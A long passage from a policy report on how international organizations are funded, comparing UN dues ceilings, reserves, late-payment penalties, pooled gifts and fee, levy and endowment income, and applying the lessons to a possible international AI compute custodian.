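Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Araghchi* (2026) that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had accused the United States of crippling the OPCW. Iran has reason to care, since Iraqi chemical attacks killed and injured many Iranians in the 1980s. The accusation also helps Iran present the United States as the country undermining arms control while Iran is keeping nuclear inspectors away from most of its own sites.

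## Changing the rules for dues: ceilings, reserves, penalties and pooled gifts

Unpaid American dues probably left the OPCW about 18% short of its 2026 budget. If no member had owed more than 10% of the budget, the same default would have cost it about 8%. A lower ceiling is one of several rule changes that would keep governments as the funders but limit the harm each could do to a secretariat. UN members have discussed such changes since the 1980s and rejected most of them.

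### A lower ceiling on any one share

Supporters of a lower ceiling usually credit the idea to Olof Palme, then Sweden's prime minister, who addressed the General Assembly on 21 October 1985. The United States then owed 25% of the regular budget, and Congress had just passed the Kassebaum amendment. Palme (1985), in *Statement by Prime Minister Olof Palme of Sweden*, argued that spreading the dues more evenly would make the UN "less dependent on contributions from any single member State", and accepted that other members would have to pay somewhat more. But he presented the idea as one that others had put forward, named no percentage and offered only to discuss it. Later accounts give figures of 10% (Deen 2018, *Is it Time to End Cheque Book Diplomacy at the UN?*) and 10 to 12% (Childers 1995, *Financing the United Nations*).

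Under the current scale, the United States owes 22% and China 20.004%, which leaves 57.996% for everyone else. If 10% were the most that any member could owe, the others would have to cover 80%:

80 ÷ 57.996 = 1.379

Their bills would rise by about 38%. Japan would end up just below the new ceiling, so no third member would need a cap.

| Member | Rate now | Rate with a 10% ceiling | Change in 2026 bill |
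|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 10.000% | −$414.1 million |
| China | 20.004% | 10.000% | −$345.2 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | 9.559% | +$90.7 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | 7.852% | +$74.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 5.505% | +$52.2 million |
| India | 1.106% | 1.526% | +$14.5 million |

The separate ceiling for the least developed countries would protect those already at it and add very slightly to the other bills.

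The five largest payers would then owe about 43% of the budget, roughly what the United States and China owe together today. Five governments would have to stop paying to do the damage that two can do now. The ceiling would therefore make it harder both to starve the secretariat of money and to steer it by threatening to withhold dues.

Its effect on gifts is less certain. If the United States paid a smaller share of any increase in dues, it would have less reason to prefer earmarked projects. But it would also save $414 million a year, which it could give back with conditions attached.

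The oldest objection is that a ceiling is unfair. At the Assembly's first session, the United States faced a rate of 49.89% and got it reduced to 39.89%, which raised every other member's rate. In a later UN budget debate, a delegate called the ceiling "the very negation" of the principle that members pay according to their means. Childers estimated that the 25% ceiling already spared the United States about five percentage points. He agreed that a lower ceiling would depart from the principle, but he thought that depending so heavily on one government had proved too dangerous.

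The ceiling would have lowered Washington's bill, but James Paul, who ran the research group Global Policy Forum for almost 20 years, told Deen that Secretary of State George Shultz rejected it because the United States wanted to keep its financial hold on the UN. Childers thought European governments kept quiet because they did not want to help the United States escape its arrears. Gautam (2017), in *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations*, reports that these governments were unwilling to pay more. All three men favoured the ceiling and none spoke for the governments concerned, so this is fairly weak evidence about motives. The American motive is plausible, though, since the Kassebaum amendment had tied votes to dues.

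Washington later wanted the savings more, and in 2000 it won the cut from 25% to 22%. So the other members are probably harder to persuade now. They accepted a 4% increase in 2000, but at UNESCO they let the budget shrink rather than pay 28% more to replace the American share. Paul suggests phasing in the new ceiling over ten years, which would mean increases of about 3.3% a year. In 1996 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed a milder ceiling of 15 to 20%. On today's scale, a 15% ceiling would raise other members' bills by 21%, and a 20% ceiling would raise them by 3.5%.

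A lower rate would also tighten the debt limit in Article 19. After two years at 10% of the regular budget, the American limit would fall from about $4.3 billion to about $3.4 billion, well below what the United States owed in September 2026. Childers wanted the new rate to begin only once the United States had cleared its arrears. That would avoid this problem but give Washington a reason to reject the deal.

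### How long a reserve lasts

A reserve lets a secretariat keep working while it waits for a payment. Suppose the budget is 1 per year, the reserve holds r years of budget, and a member that owes a share s stops paying. The other members still provide 1 − s, so the secretariat has to take s from the reserve each year to carry on as planned. After T years it has taken s × T, and the money runs out when that equals r:

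T = r ÷ s

A three-month reserve is 0.25 of a year's budget. Against a payer of 22% it lasts 0.25 ÷ 0.22 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months. If payers of 42% stop together, it lasts about 7 months. A lower ceiling would stretch the same reserve:

| Ceiling on one member's share | Increase in other members' bills | Reserve lasts if the United States stops | Reserve lasts if China stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
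| 22% (current) | None | 14 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 3.5% | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 15% | 21% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 38% | 30 months | 15 months |

These figures assume that the reserve is full and in cash when the payments stop, that every other member pays in full and as steadily as the secretariat spends, that costs stay level, and that the secretariat owes no refunds. The UN has rarely met all of these conditions. Many members pay late, so part of the reserve is often already in use when a larger default begins.

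When full, the UN's Working Capital Fund holds enough to cover about 26 days of the 2026 budget. It could replace missing American dues for about four months, or missing American and Chinese dues for about two. In the autumn of 2024, the Secretariat needed more than the fund held. It borrowed the fund's entire $250 million to meet the September payroll, took $226.9 million from the Special Account in October, and on 1 November borrowed $130 million from closed tribunals to pay that month's salaries. According to the United Nations, it still almost ran out of cash in December. It had started the year with only $67 million in reserve and had been holding back $350 million of spending since January.

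The UN's management chief, Catherine Pollard, acknowledged in PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch* (2026) that the two reserves were empty again at the start of 2026. They must be refilled before they can be used again. The 2026 change to the credit rule reduces refunds but does not put new cash into the fund.

In February 1993 a group of financiers recommended raising the Working Capital Fund from $100 million to $200 million. According to *A victim of its own popularity?*, the Ford Foundation had assembled the group at the Secretary-General's request, and it was led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Shijuro Ogata, a former Japanese development banker. Childers recounts that when the members first saw the UN's budget figures, they found the sums so small that they asked whether the tables contained misprints.

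That November, governments discussed the recommendation in a debate summarized in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 24th Meeting* (1993). The American delegate opposed a larger fund without giving a reason. Malaysia doubted that it would improve the cash flow. Namibia, which had paid its own dues in full, would not consider an increase until members had paid much more of what they owed. The fund has since grown from $100 million to $250 million, but the budget has grown faster. The fund therefore covers fewer days of dues than it did in 1993, when it covered about 34 and Volcker and Ogata already thought it too small.

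Namibia's objection points to a real difficulty. A three-month reserve would require about $863 million, which is $613 million more than the fund holds when full. If members shared the cost according to the scale, the United States and China would owe 42% of the new money. If they didn't pay, the other members would be financing a reserve to cover shortfalls caused by two governments that had not contributed to it.

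A reserve helps against starving mainly when dues are late rather than lost. It also gives members time to refuse a demand from a government that is withholding dues. But the Kassebaum dispute lasted for years, and the United States paid UNESCO no dues between 2011 and its departure in 2018. If the whole American share had been missing, a 14-month reserve would have run out early in both cases. A reserve also doesn't stop donors from steering the secretariat through gifts.

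### Interest, borrowing and lost votes

Boutros-Ghali wanted to charge interest on late dues and borrow from commercial lenders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Chief Rips Failure to Pay Members’ Dues*, which covered his first annual report in 1992. The Volcker-Ogata group supported charging interest but rejected borrowing, and suggested letting members pay in quarterly instalments.

Few members supported borrowing in the November 1993 debate, and Malaysia, Mexico, Namibia, Ukraine and the United States opposed it. Ukraine argued that it would increase spending and worsen the UN's debts. If the UN borrowed because some members were in arrears, the members that pay would also have to cover the interest, unless the UN could recover it from the debtors.

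Governments were more divided over charging interest on arrears. Argentina was willing to consider it for future arrears, and Namibia was open to discussing it. The United States warned that governments might subtract the interest from their voluntary contributions, so the UN would gain nothing. Bulgaria asked whether interest would improve cash flow at all, and Ukraine pointed out that penalties would fall hardest on countries in economic trouble. The American delegate said instalments would not change when his government paid, and Malaysia feared that members that paid everything in January would start paying quarterly.

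An interest charge would probably work better on governments that pay late than on those that refuse to pay. At 5% a year, a member that paid $430 million seven months late, roughly what China did in 2026, would owe about $12.5 million extra, which would give a finance ministry that intends to pay a reason to do so sooner. Interest on the American debt to the regular budget in September 2026 would be about $65 million a year, but a government that has not paid the debt can leave the interest unpaid too. The charge would still matter if the UN counted it under Article 19, because the debt would then reach the limit sooner.

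A 1998 plan described by the United Nations (1998) would have combined borrowing with interest. Governments would put money into a credit fund. When a member's dues were 90 days late, the Secretary-General would ask it for a payment date in a legal form that he could pledge as security for an advance. The late payer would bear the cost of the advance, and the governments that had supplied the money would get credits. This put the cost on the right members, but it depended on the debtor agreeing to name a date, and a member withholding dues to force a policy change would have no reason to agree. The UN still charges no interest on late dues.

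A working group of the General Assembly met 69 times in 1995 and 1996 to discuss arrears, incentives, penalties and the scale of assessments. The United Nations' *Report of the High-level Open-ended Working Group on the Financial Situation* (1996) records that its members could not agree even on what had caused the crisis. Many blamed large contributors for not paying in full and on time, while others blamed a scale that they thought divided the costs unfairly. Penalties would make sense to the first group, but the second would see them as punishing members for refusing an unfair bill. In 1997 Ernst Sucharipa of Austria, one of the working group's vice-chairmen, conceded that it had found no "magic formula" (United Nations, 1997).

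The organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, although the treaty has not entered into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its rule on unpaid dues is stricter than the UN's. A member loses its vote if it has not paid in full within a year of receiving its bill. The United States, the largest contributor, lost its vote this way in May 2007. It owed $38 million and was responsible for nearly a quarter of a $100 million budget, The Washington Times (2007) reported. Under the UN's rule it would have kept its vote, because it owed less than two years of dues, which would have come to almost $50 million.

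This shows that an organization can apply a quick penalty to a great power, which the General Assembly avoided doing in 1964. It is weaker evidence that the penalty makes a great power pay. Losing the right to vote matters little in a technical body that mostly works by consensus, and officials worried that the American arrears would encourage other governments to withhold their dues.

The rule later caused a different problem, because members in good standing could influence an election by deciding which debtors took part. In July 2020, when the pandemic had strained many budgets, more than 70 members were behind on their dues, according to Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision*. The members were about to choose the organization's next head. A group of 29 (25 in another account) asked to have their votes back because of exceptional circumstances. An African proposal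 to restore all of them failed to win the required two-thirds, and the members restored nine. Canada had presented the list of nine, with support from the United States, Britain and other Western governments, according to diplomats who spoke to PassBlue for *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020).

The penalty will become milder once the treaty is in force. Under the text published by Justice Canada, a member loses its vote only when it owes two full years' dues, as under the UN Charter.

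Childers proposed a penalty that a rich debtor would feel more. The UN would stop buying from companies in any country that withheld its dues for reasons other than economic hardship. American firms were then earning about $400 million a year from UN purchases, more than the $315 million the United States owed the regular budget. Those firms would have had a reason to lobby Congress for payment, and they could have done so more effectively than any foreign government. But the UN would sometimes have to buy from more expensive suppliers, and a large contributor might respond by withholding more.

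All these penalties are meant to keep governments from starving an institution of funds. They could also discourage a government from withholding dues to change a policy, but they can't stop a donor that pays its dues on time from using its gifts to steer the institution.

### Multi-year pledges and pooled funds

The Volcker-Ogata group recommended negotiated pledges for agencies that depend on gifts. Donors bargain over their contributions together before committing, so each government can see what the others will give. The World Bank's International Development Association does this every three years in what it calls a replenishment.

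Its latest replenishment held up well. In December 2024 donors pledged $23.7 billion, slightly more than the $23.5 billion pledged three years earlier, though inflation had reduced what the money could buy. The Trump administration later sought $3.2 billion for the American share instead of the $4 billion President Biden had promised, which reduced the total by about 3%.

The Global Fund did much worse. It asked for $18 billion for its next three-year cycle, and donors pledged $11.34 billion, or 63%, at its November 2025 conference. The previous round had raised $15.7 billion. The American pledge fell from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, which explains only about a third of the drop between rounds. A few donors had yet to announce their pledges, but the gap was too large for them to close.

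The two funds may have fared differently partly because the Development Association lends money. Repayments and borrowing let it turn $23.7 billion of gifts into about $100 billion of aid, so a donor gets more for each dollar. An inspectorate would have no loans to collect, so its position would be closer to the Global Fund's.

Pledges keep a secretariat funded between rounds, if parliaments release the money each year. But much of its income then comes up for renewal at once, which gives large donors leverage. The United States used this kind of leverage to get the World Bank's inspection panel created in 1993. Staggering the pledges so that a third expired each year would make any one round less risky, but donors would lose the assurance that everyone was committing together.

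Pooled funds deal more directly with steering by donors. Several donors pay into one account with a broad purpose, such as epidemic preparedness, and the organization decides which projects to support. No donor can trace its money to a particular project. Gifts to WHO tied only to a broad theme grew much faster than fully flexible ones, which suggests that donors will accept this arrangement within limits. Donors that must show their own results at home resist going further.

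Pooling also fails if the largest donor sets the conditions. The United States directed its $2 billion pledge for humanitarian relief in 2026 into pooled funds run by the UN, but it chose which countries the funds would serve. Even without setting conditions, a donor that supplies 40% of a pool can threaten to leave it. The organization could limit each donor's share, as a ceiling does for dues, but it would have to turn away some of its largest donor's money.

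Governments can already give unearmarked money to the UN's regular budget. Global Policy Forum's *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* points out that since the 1970s a special account has let them cover what other members fail to pay. Such a gift would keep the approved programme going without letting the donor steer it. But the donor would have no project to show its voters, and the members in arrears would be under less pressure to pay.

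## Income from fees, levies and invested funds

Ceilings, reserves and pooled gifts all leave governments paying the bills. Some international bodies instead get most of their money by charging fees, taxing an industry, taking a share of a market or earning interest. One IAEA project raised enough money to cover about 20 years of costs before it opened. None of these bodies needs the US Congress to vote it money every year, but each depends on something else.

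| Body | Who pays | Rate | Amount | Who can change the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Patent and trademark applicants | About 1,280 Swiss francs per international patent application | CHF 452 million a year in fees | Member states |
| European Coal and Steel Community | Coal and steel producers | 0.3% of the value of output at first, 0.9% later in 1953, zero from 1998 | Roughly $50 million a year in the mid-1950s | Its own executive, up to 1% |
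| Oil-spill compensation fund | Companies that receive oil by sea | About 2.4 pence a tonne in the latest round | £34.5 million in the latest round | Member states, every year |
| Adaptation Fund | Developers of carbon-credit projects | 2% of their credits, 5% in a new market | About $200 million in total, mostly before 2013 | Parties to the climate treaties |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Governments that borrow from it | 0.6 percentage points above a base interest rate, more on large loans | Enough to cover $1.5 billion a year of net running costs | Its Executive Board |

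### Patent fees at WIPO

WIPO is a UN specialized agency in Geneva. A company that wants patents in 20 countries can send one application through WIPO. WIPO checks the paperwork, publishes the application and passes it to the national patent offices, which each decide whether to grant a patent.

WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of CHF 945 million over two years. Fees make up 96% of this (76% is from patent fees), and members' dues less than 4%, or CHF 35.2 million. Fees alone would cover the CHF 885 million that WIPO plans to spend, before accounting adjustments. Saez (2017), in *WIPO, A Well-Funded UN Agency, Presents Its Next Budget To Members*, called WIPO the only UN organization able to fund its budget from user fees. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that WIPO proposed cutting members' dues by 10% that year to help governments with tight budgets.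 Dues are now back to about their level before the proposal.

WIPO's weakness is its reliance on one product, international patent applications. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) reported that it was already looking for other sources of income in 2018 (the PCT is the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which governs these applications). Patent fees were then about 77% of its expected income, almost the same share as now. WIPO expects them to bring in 3.5% less in 2026–27 than it had planned for the previous two years. That loss is small compared with a missing 22% of dues, and WIPO had allowed for it by basing its budget on its economist's cautious forecast.

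Applicants from China and the United States file a little under half of all international patent applications, so WIPO's income is about as concentrated as the UN's. But it comes from thousands of companies and inventors who want the service, so a government could cut off this income only by stopping its own inventors from using the system.

Members still decide how WIPO spends the money. When they negotiated the 2026–27 budget, the United States wanted to remove all references to the UN's development goals, Izquierdo reports, but most countries wanted to keep them, and the references stayed. WIPO plans to spend CHF 207 million on development, 13% more than in the previous budget, while its total spending rises by 3.2%. Applicants, many of them large companies in rich countries, are therefore paying for help to poorer countries that their own governments might not have funded.

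WIPO has little reason to be lenient with applicants, because it doesn't decide who gets a patent. An agency funded by fees from the companies it licensed would have more reason. If it charged only for successful applications, it would lose the fee each time it refused one. Charging for every application would remove that incentive to approve, but a strict agency might still drive away future applicants if they could apply elsewhere.

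### Levies on steelmakers and oil importers

A levy is compulsory, so an organization can collect it even from payers who want nothing from it. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created by treaty in 1951, charged one on coal and steel production. Its executive, the High Authority, could set the rate at up to 1% of the average value of output, but needed the consent of two-thirds of the member governments to go higher. The rate started at 0.3% in January 1953 and reached 0.9% within the year.

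Producers paid the levy directly to the High Authority. It could charge up to 5% extra on an overdue bill for each quarter of delay, and national authorities had to enforce its demands for payment. The UN can neither charge for late payment nor have national authorities enforce its bills. The levy also made the High Authority a credible borrower, and in 1954 the United States lent it $100 million, which the High Authority then lent to coal and steel firms.

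The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) use a levy to pay fishermen, hotel owners and others who lose money when a tanker spills oil and the shipowner's insurance is missing or too small. Iraq became the 123rd member state of the main fund, according to IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Each member state reports which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, and how much. The members decide how much money the fund needs, divide it by the total tonnage, and the fund's director bills each company directly. Governments owe nothing unless they have volunteered to pay. The IOPC Funds (2025) set these charges for payment by March 2026:

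| Purpose | Total levy | Bill for a company that received 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Administration and smaller claims | £8.0 million | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, 2018 | £6.5 million | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* spill, 2023 | £5.0 million | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, 2024 | £15.0 million | £104,126 |
| Total | £34.5 million | £236,073 |

The charge for each spill depends on how much oil a company received in the year before the spill, so a company cannot avoid it by importing less afterwards. Once the fund has settled all the claims, it returns any money left over. It collected £118 million for the 1999 *Erika* spill and later returned £51 million. Unlike the UN under its old credit rule, the fund had received the money it refunded.

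By November 2025, companies had paid 99.58% of everything the fund had ever billed, according to the minutes of the IOPC Funds (2025). But the fund can bill a company only if it knows about the company's oil. Thirty member states had reports outstanding, and eight had reports missing for five years or more. The fund fills some gaps with estimates. The tonnage it used for the latest general levy was only about 1.4% above what members had reported by the end of 2025, so the missing reports probably cover little oil.

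The fund can delay paying a government's own spill claims if that government has not sent its reports. In November 2025 members extended this approach to cases where missing reports had cost the fund money. One member objected that the treaty did not allow such delays. The penalty should worry a country with a long coast and many passing tankers, but a landlocked importer would have little to lose.

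Foreign banks can also stop a levy payment. Iran told the meeting that it had tried several times to pay its overdue contributions but that sanctions had blocked the transfers. The fund suspended interest on the debt, and Iran suggested paying through the UN Development Programme's accounts.

The fund also cannot control its largest cost. Sanctions have led more old and poorly insured tankers to carry oil, and if one of them has an accident, oil importers may have to cover what an insurer would normally pay. Members warned that these ships threatened the fund's finances.

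A levy on trade spreads the cost differently from the UN's scale of assessments. According to IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026), India received 17.3% of the oil subject to the levy, Japan 9.9% and South Korea 9.8%. India pays only 1.1% of the UN's regular budget. The United States does not belong to the fund, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong, which received 0.4%. An international levy can therefore work without the UN's two largest payers, at least if they do not control most of the activity it taxes. A levy on AI chips or computing would not meet that condition, because the United States and China control most of both.

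India's large share may also matter politically. In 2025 India proposed a conference to revise the treaty behind the fund, according to a meeting agenda of the IOPC Funds (2025). Members have limited one country's share before. When a second fund for very large spills charged its first levy in 2006, Japanese companies had received 31.6% of the oil. A temporary cap reduced their share of the levy to 20%, so companies in other countries paid 17% more per tonne. The cap ended in 2010, once the membership had grown to cover a billion tonnes of oil.

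### The Adaptation Fund and the price of carbon

The Adaptation Fund pays for projects that help developing countries cope with climate change. Governments set it up in 2001 and first meant it to live entirely on a share of carbon credits, according to Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a project that cut emissions in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided. Companies in richer countries bought the credits to help meet their own emissions limits. The fund got 2% of most projects' credits, and the World Bank sold them for it:

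income = 0.02 × number of credits issued × price

If projects earned 300 million credits in a year, roughly the pace of 2011 and 2012, the fund received 6 million. At €12 each, about the price in early 2011, they were worth €72 million. By the end of 2012 the price had fallen below €1, and at €0.40 the same credits were worth €2.4 million.

The 2% share stayed the same throughout, but the fund had no control over the price of the credits. European companies were the main buyers. The recession had left them with fewer emissions to cover while new projects kept producing credits, and the European Union restricted which credits its companies could use from 2013. The rule change cut the fund's income even though no government had withheld a payment.

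The fund has since depended mostly on donations. It tries to raise $300 million a year, but at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 it received pledges of only $50.2 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* reported that Spain had promised $27.8 million, more than half of the total, and that the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia had promised nothing. The fund announced the result in *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million* (Lee 2026). Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund* calls the total the lowest on record.

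A new carbon market under the Paris Agreement should give the Adaptation Fund 5% of its credits, more than twice the old share. The fund needs a new agreement with the World Bank to sell them. *Fight Over Adaptation Fund Matters to Continue at COP 31* (Palmuu, 2026) describes how that agreement stalled. By June 2026 governments had agreed on the text, but Switzerland, the European Union and the United Kingdom would not adopt it without a decision on how to describe the countries entitled to seats on the fund's board. Developing countries, which hold most of the seats, accused them of taking the money hostage, and Switzerland replied that both sides were doing so.

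Governments settled the dispute in Antalya after two years, but the fund has not yet sold any credits from the new market. A dispute over another matter can therefore delay even a share of income written into a treaty.

### Interest, gold and endowments

The IMF lends to governments that have trouble paying their foreign bills. It charges them more interest than it pays the members whose money it lends, and the difference helps cover its running costs. Members do not pay annual dues. The IMF's *FY2026 Budget Outturn* (2026) puts net spending from its own resources at $1,505 million for the year ending April 2026.

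The IMF's income from lending rises when many countries are in financial trouble and falls when they recover. Brazil and Argentina repaid their IMF loans early around the start of 2006, few new crises followed, and by 2008 the IMF was planning to cut about 380 posts. A committee led by Andrew Crockett, a former head of the Bank for International Settlements, had recommended selling some of the IMF's gold and investing the profits.

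The sale needed 85% of members' votes. The United States, the largest member, held about 17%, enough to block it, and could not vote in favour without permission from Congress, which did not give it until June 2009. The IMF then sold 403 tonnes of gold and set aside almost $7 billion of the profits as an endowment to make itself less dependent on lending. By that time the global financial crisis had brought borrowers back.

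An endowment has to be very large to support even a modest organization. If it earns a return of *r* after inflation and has to last forever, the capital required is:

capital = yearly cost ÷ r

The IAEA spends €171.4 million a year in dues on inspections. An endowment of €5.7 billion could cover this permanently at a 3% return, or €8.6 billion at 2%. If the agency could use up the endowment over 20 years, it would need only about €2.55 billion at 3%, but it would then have to find new donors. The IMF's endowment, at a 3% payout on its original value, would cover less than a seventh of the organization's current net running costs.

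When the Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002, the Community left about €1.6 billion, which the European Union invested to pay for coal and steel research. Interest rates then fell, and the research budget shrank with them even though governments had not cut off the money. In 2021 the EU decided to sell some of the investments so that it could spend €111 million a year until 2027, which leaves less capital for later.

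The IMF can pay for its own core work, but it also takes gifts. Outside money, mostly from donors who fund training and advice for governments, covered $242 million of its $1,790 million spending in 2025–26, or 13.5%. About two-thirds of the outside money spent on personnel went to people who were not regular staff, such as experts and contractors, compared with 12% of the personnel spending the IMF funded itself. UN agencies that depend on gifts also have fewer permanent employees, though short contracts may simply suit training work.

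### The IAEA's fuel bank

The IAEA's fuel bank is the closest existing case to a compute custodian, because the agency holds something valuable and releases it only under agreed conditions. The bank, in Kazakhstan, stores low-enriched uranium, the raw material for most reactor fuel. A country whose normal supply fails can apply to buy some. The founders hoped this backup supply would persuade countries not to build their own enrichment plants, which can also produce material for nuclear weapons.

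The idea got its first money from the investor Warren Buffett. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organization that he advised, offered the IAEA $50 million of his money. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, a history by one of the project's founders, IAEA members had to provide another $100 million and the agency had to approve the bank, both within two years. Buffett later granted three one-year extensions.

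NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* lists what the agency received:

| Donor | Amount received |
|---|---|
| NTI | $50 million |
| United States | $49.5 million |
| European Commission | €22.8 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, as well as hosting the bank |

Pledges reached the target in March 2009, but the board did not approve the plan until December 2010. Many countries without enrichment plants feared that the bank was a way to make them give up the right to build one. The secretariat assured them that they could buy from the bank and keep that right. The plan then passed by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and one member absent. NTI had left the bank's location and the rules for buyers to the agency, so it had no formal say over who could use the bank, even though its money determined whether the bank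 would exist.

A country buying uranium must have a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA and pay to replace what it takes. The board must also not be considering any problem with that country's safeguards, so members can still influence who qualifies by opening a safeguards case. But no donor can interfere with a decision by threatening to cancel its next payment, because the agency already has the money.

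The bank opened in October 2019, 13 years after NTI's offer. NucNet reported that the $150 million would cover the bank's estimated costs for 20 years, or "at least" 20 according to a notice reproduced by Law in Action. The money would therefore last until about 2039, after which the IAEA will presumably have to raise more. Over 20 years, the bank would cost an average of $7.5 million a year, including the uranium, less than a twentieth of what inspections cost.

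The bank is cheap partly because Kazakhstan built the store, pays the storage costs and charges the IAEA one euro a year. Uranium can also sit in cylinders for years with few people looking after it, whereas a custodian that had to keep checking new data centres would need far more staff.

This makes the bank depend on its host. The agreement runs for ten years at a time and renews automatically unless Kazakhstan or the IAEA ends it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency signed transit agreements with Russia and China to move the uranium in and out. Russia also enriched some of it. The agency might have trouble delivering fuel to an approved buyer that was on bad terms with both neighbours. NTI would count the bank as a success even if no country ever used it, so these arrangements may never be seriously tested.

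### Have these bodies resisted large members better?

Having their own income has protected some of these bodies from severe funding shortfalls. While the UN was abolishing 2,900 posts, WIPO budgeted for higher spending with no reduction in posts. The oil-spill fund collects nearly everything it bills. Neither organization relies on a payment from the US or China to pay its staff.

Large members can still steer such bodies through votes, appointments and budget talks. In 2015 the United States objected to WIPO spending patent fees on a small system that protects place names such as Champagne. It held up agreement on the budget until the countries in that system promised to look for ways to cover the system's deficit. In 2020 the United States campaigned against a Chinese candidate to lead WIPO, and members elected Daren Tang of Singapore. The later dispute over development goals suggests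 that the United States does not always get its way, but WIPO's members could refuse partly because they had little American money to lose.

It is harder to tell whether American pressure changed the IMF's spending. In April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the IMF spent too much time and money on climate change, gender and social issues. In the year that followed, the IMF moved $79 million within its budget to other priorities. Much of the savings came from folding work on climate, gender and inclusion into its ordinary activities. The IMF says it had always planned to stop expanding this work after 2025. That plan may fully explain the change, but American pressure could also have made it easier to carry out. The United States has enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions, so it does not need to withhold money to have influence.

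These comparisons probably make independent income look more powerful than it is, because governments tend to allow such income where a body sells something useful or does work that few of them fear. WIPO processes applications and the oil fund compensates fishermen, whereas an inspectorate may have to accuse a government of cheating.

The Coal and Steel Community came closer to that kind of conflict, because the High Authority taxed the companies it regulated and could fine them for breaking its rules. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up across Europe, it asked member governments to declare a crisis so that it could limit production and imports. It had its own income and a legal mandate, but it still needed the governments' consent under the treaty. France, West Germany and Italy, the three largest members, refused, so the High Authority could not impose the limits.

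## Financing an AI compute custodian

No AI compute custodian exists, and the United States, which would probably owe it the most money, does not want one. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States did not join the call (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). President Trump then told the General Assembly that he opposed international regulation of AI (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). A few days later, the United States and China agreed on a much smaller step, a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

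Governments might change their minds after a serious accident, and they would then have to agree on a budget quickly.

### What the proposals say about money

Writers on the subject have thought much more about what such a body would do than about who would pay for it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) discusses four possible institutions: a commission on frontier AI, an organization that sets standards for governing the most advanced models, a collaborative that acquires AI systems and shares them with people who lack access, and a joint safety research project. A commission might have to pay a few dozen staff, while a collaborative that had to buy or build leading models could need billions of dollars.

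Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) adds a way to enforce the rules. National regulators could approve or refuse large training runs, and an International AI Agency would check that each country's regulation was adequate. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency that gets reports of computing use directly from the hardware and agrees with its members on limits that then become national law.

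*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that makes all AI research public. Governments could then see what each other's companies were doing. Such a deal might need a smaller central staff, because national governments and outside researchers would do much of the checking.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to designing a compute custodian. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The paper's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be present at the data centre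 and approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it could start. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility open to inspection.

The draft covers funding in one sentence. Only members of the coalition's Executive Council pay dues, and the Council decides how to divide them. At first the Council has two members, the United States and China. They must approve the budget by consensus, and the funding clause has no fallback if they don't. They also jointly appoint the director-general of the technical body that runs the system and can recall that person at any time.

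If the two governments split the cost evenly, each would supply half of the income, more than twice the largest share that any member owes the UN. One missed payment could close the body within months. Scher and colleagues defend concentrating authority this way because the two countries dominate AI and a small council can adapt the rules quickly. Either government can also veto the technical body's decisions openly, so it would have less need to use funding to influence them. Other countries would not contribute and would have no vote on the budget.

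### How the UN pays for its AI panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to publish a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel cannot approve or forbid anything. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits it to non-military AI and requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive".

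Members paid no new dues for the panel. In the resolution, they asked the Secretariat to support it "within existing resources and mandates". The Secretariat was soon cutting posts, so any staff time it gave the panel had to come from other work.

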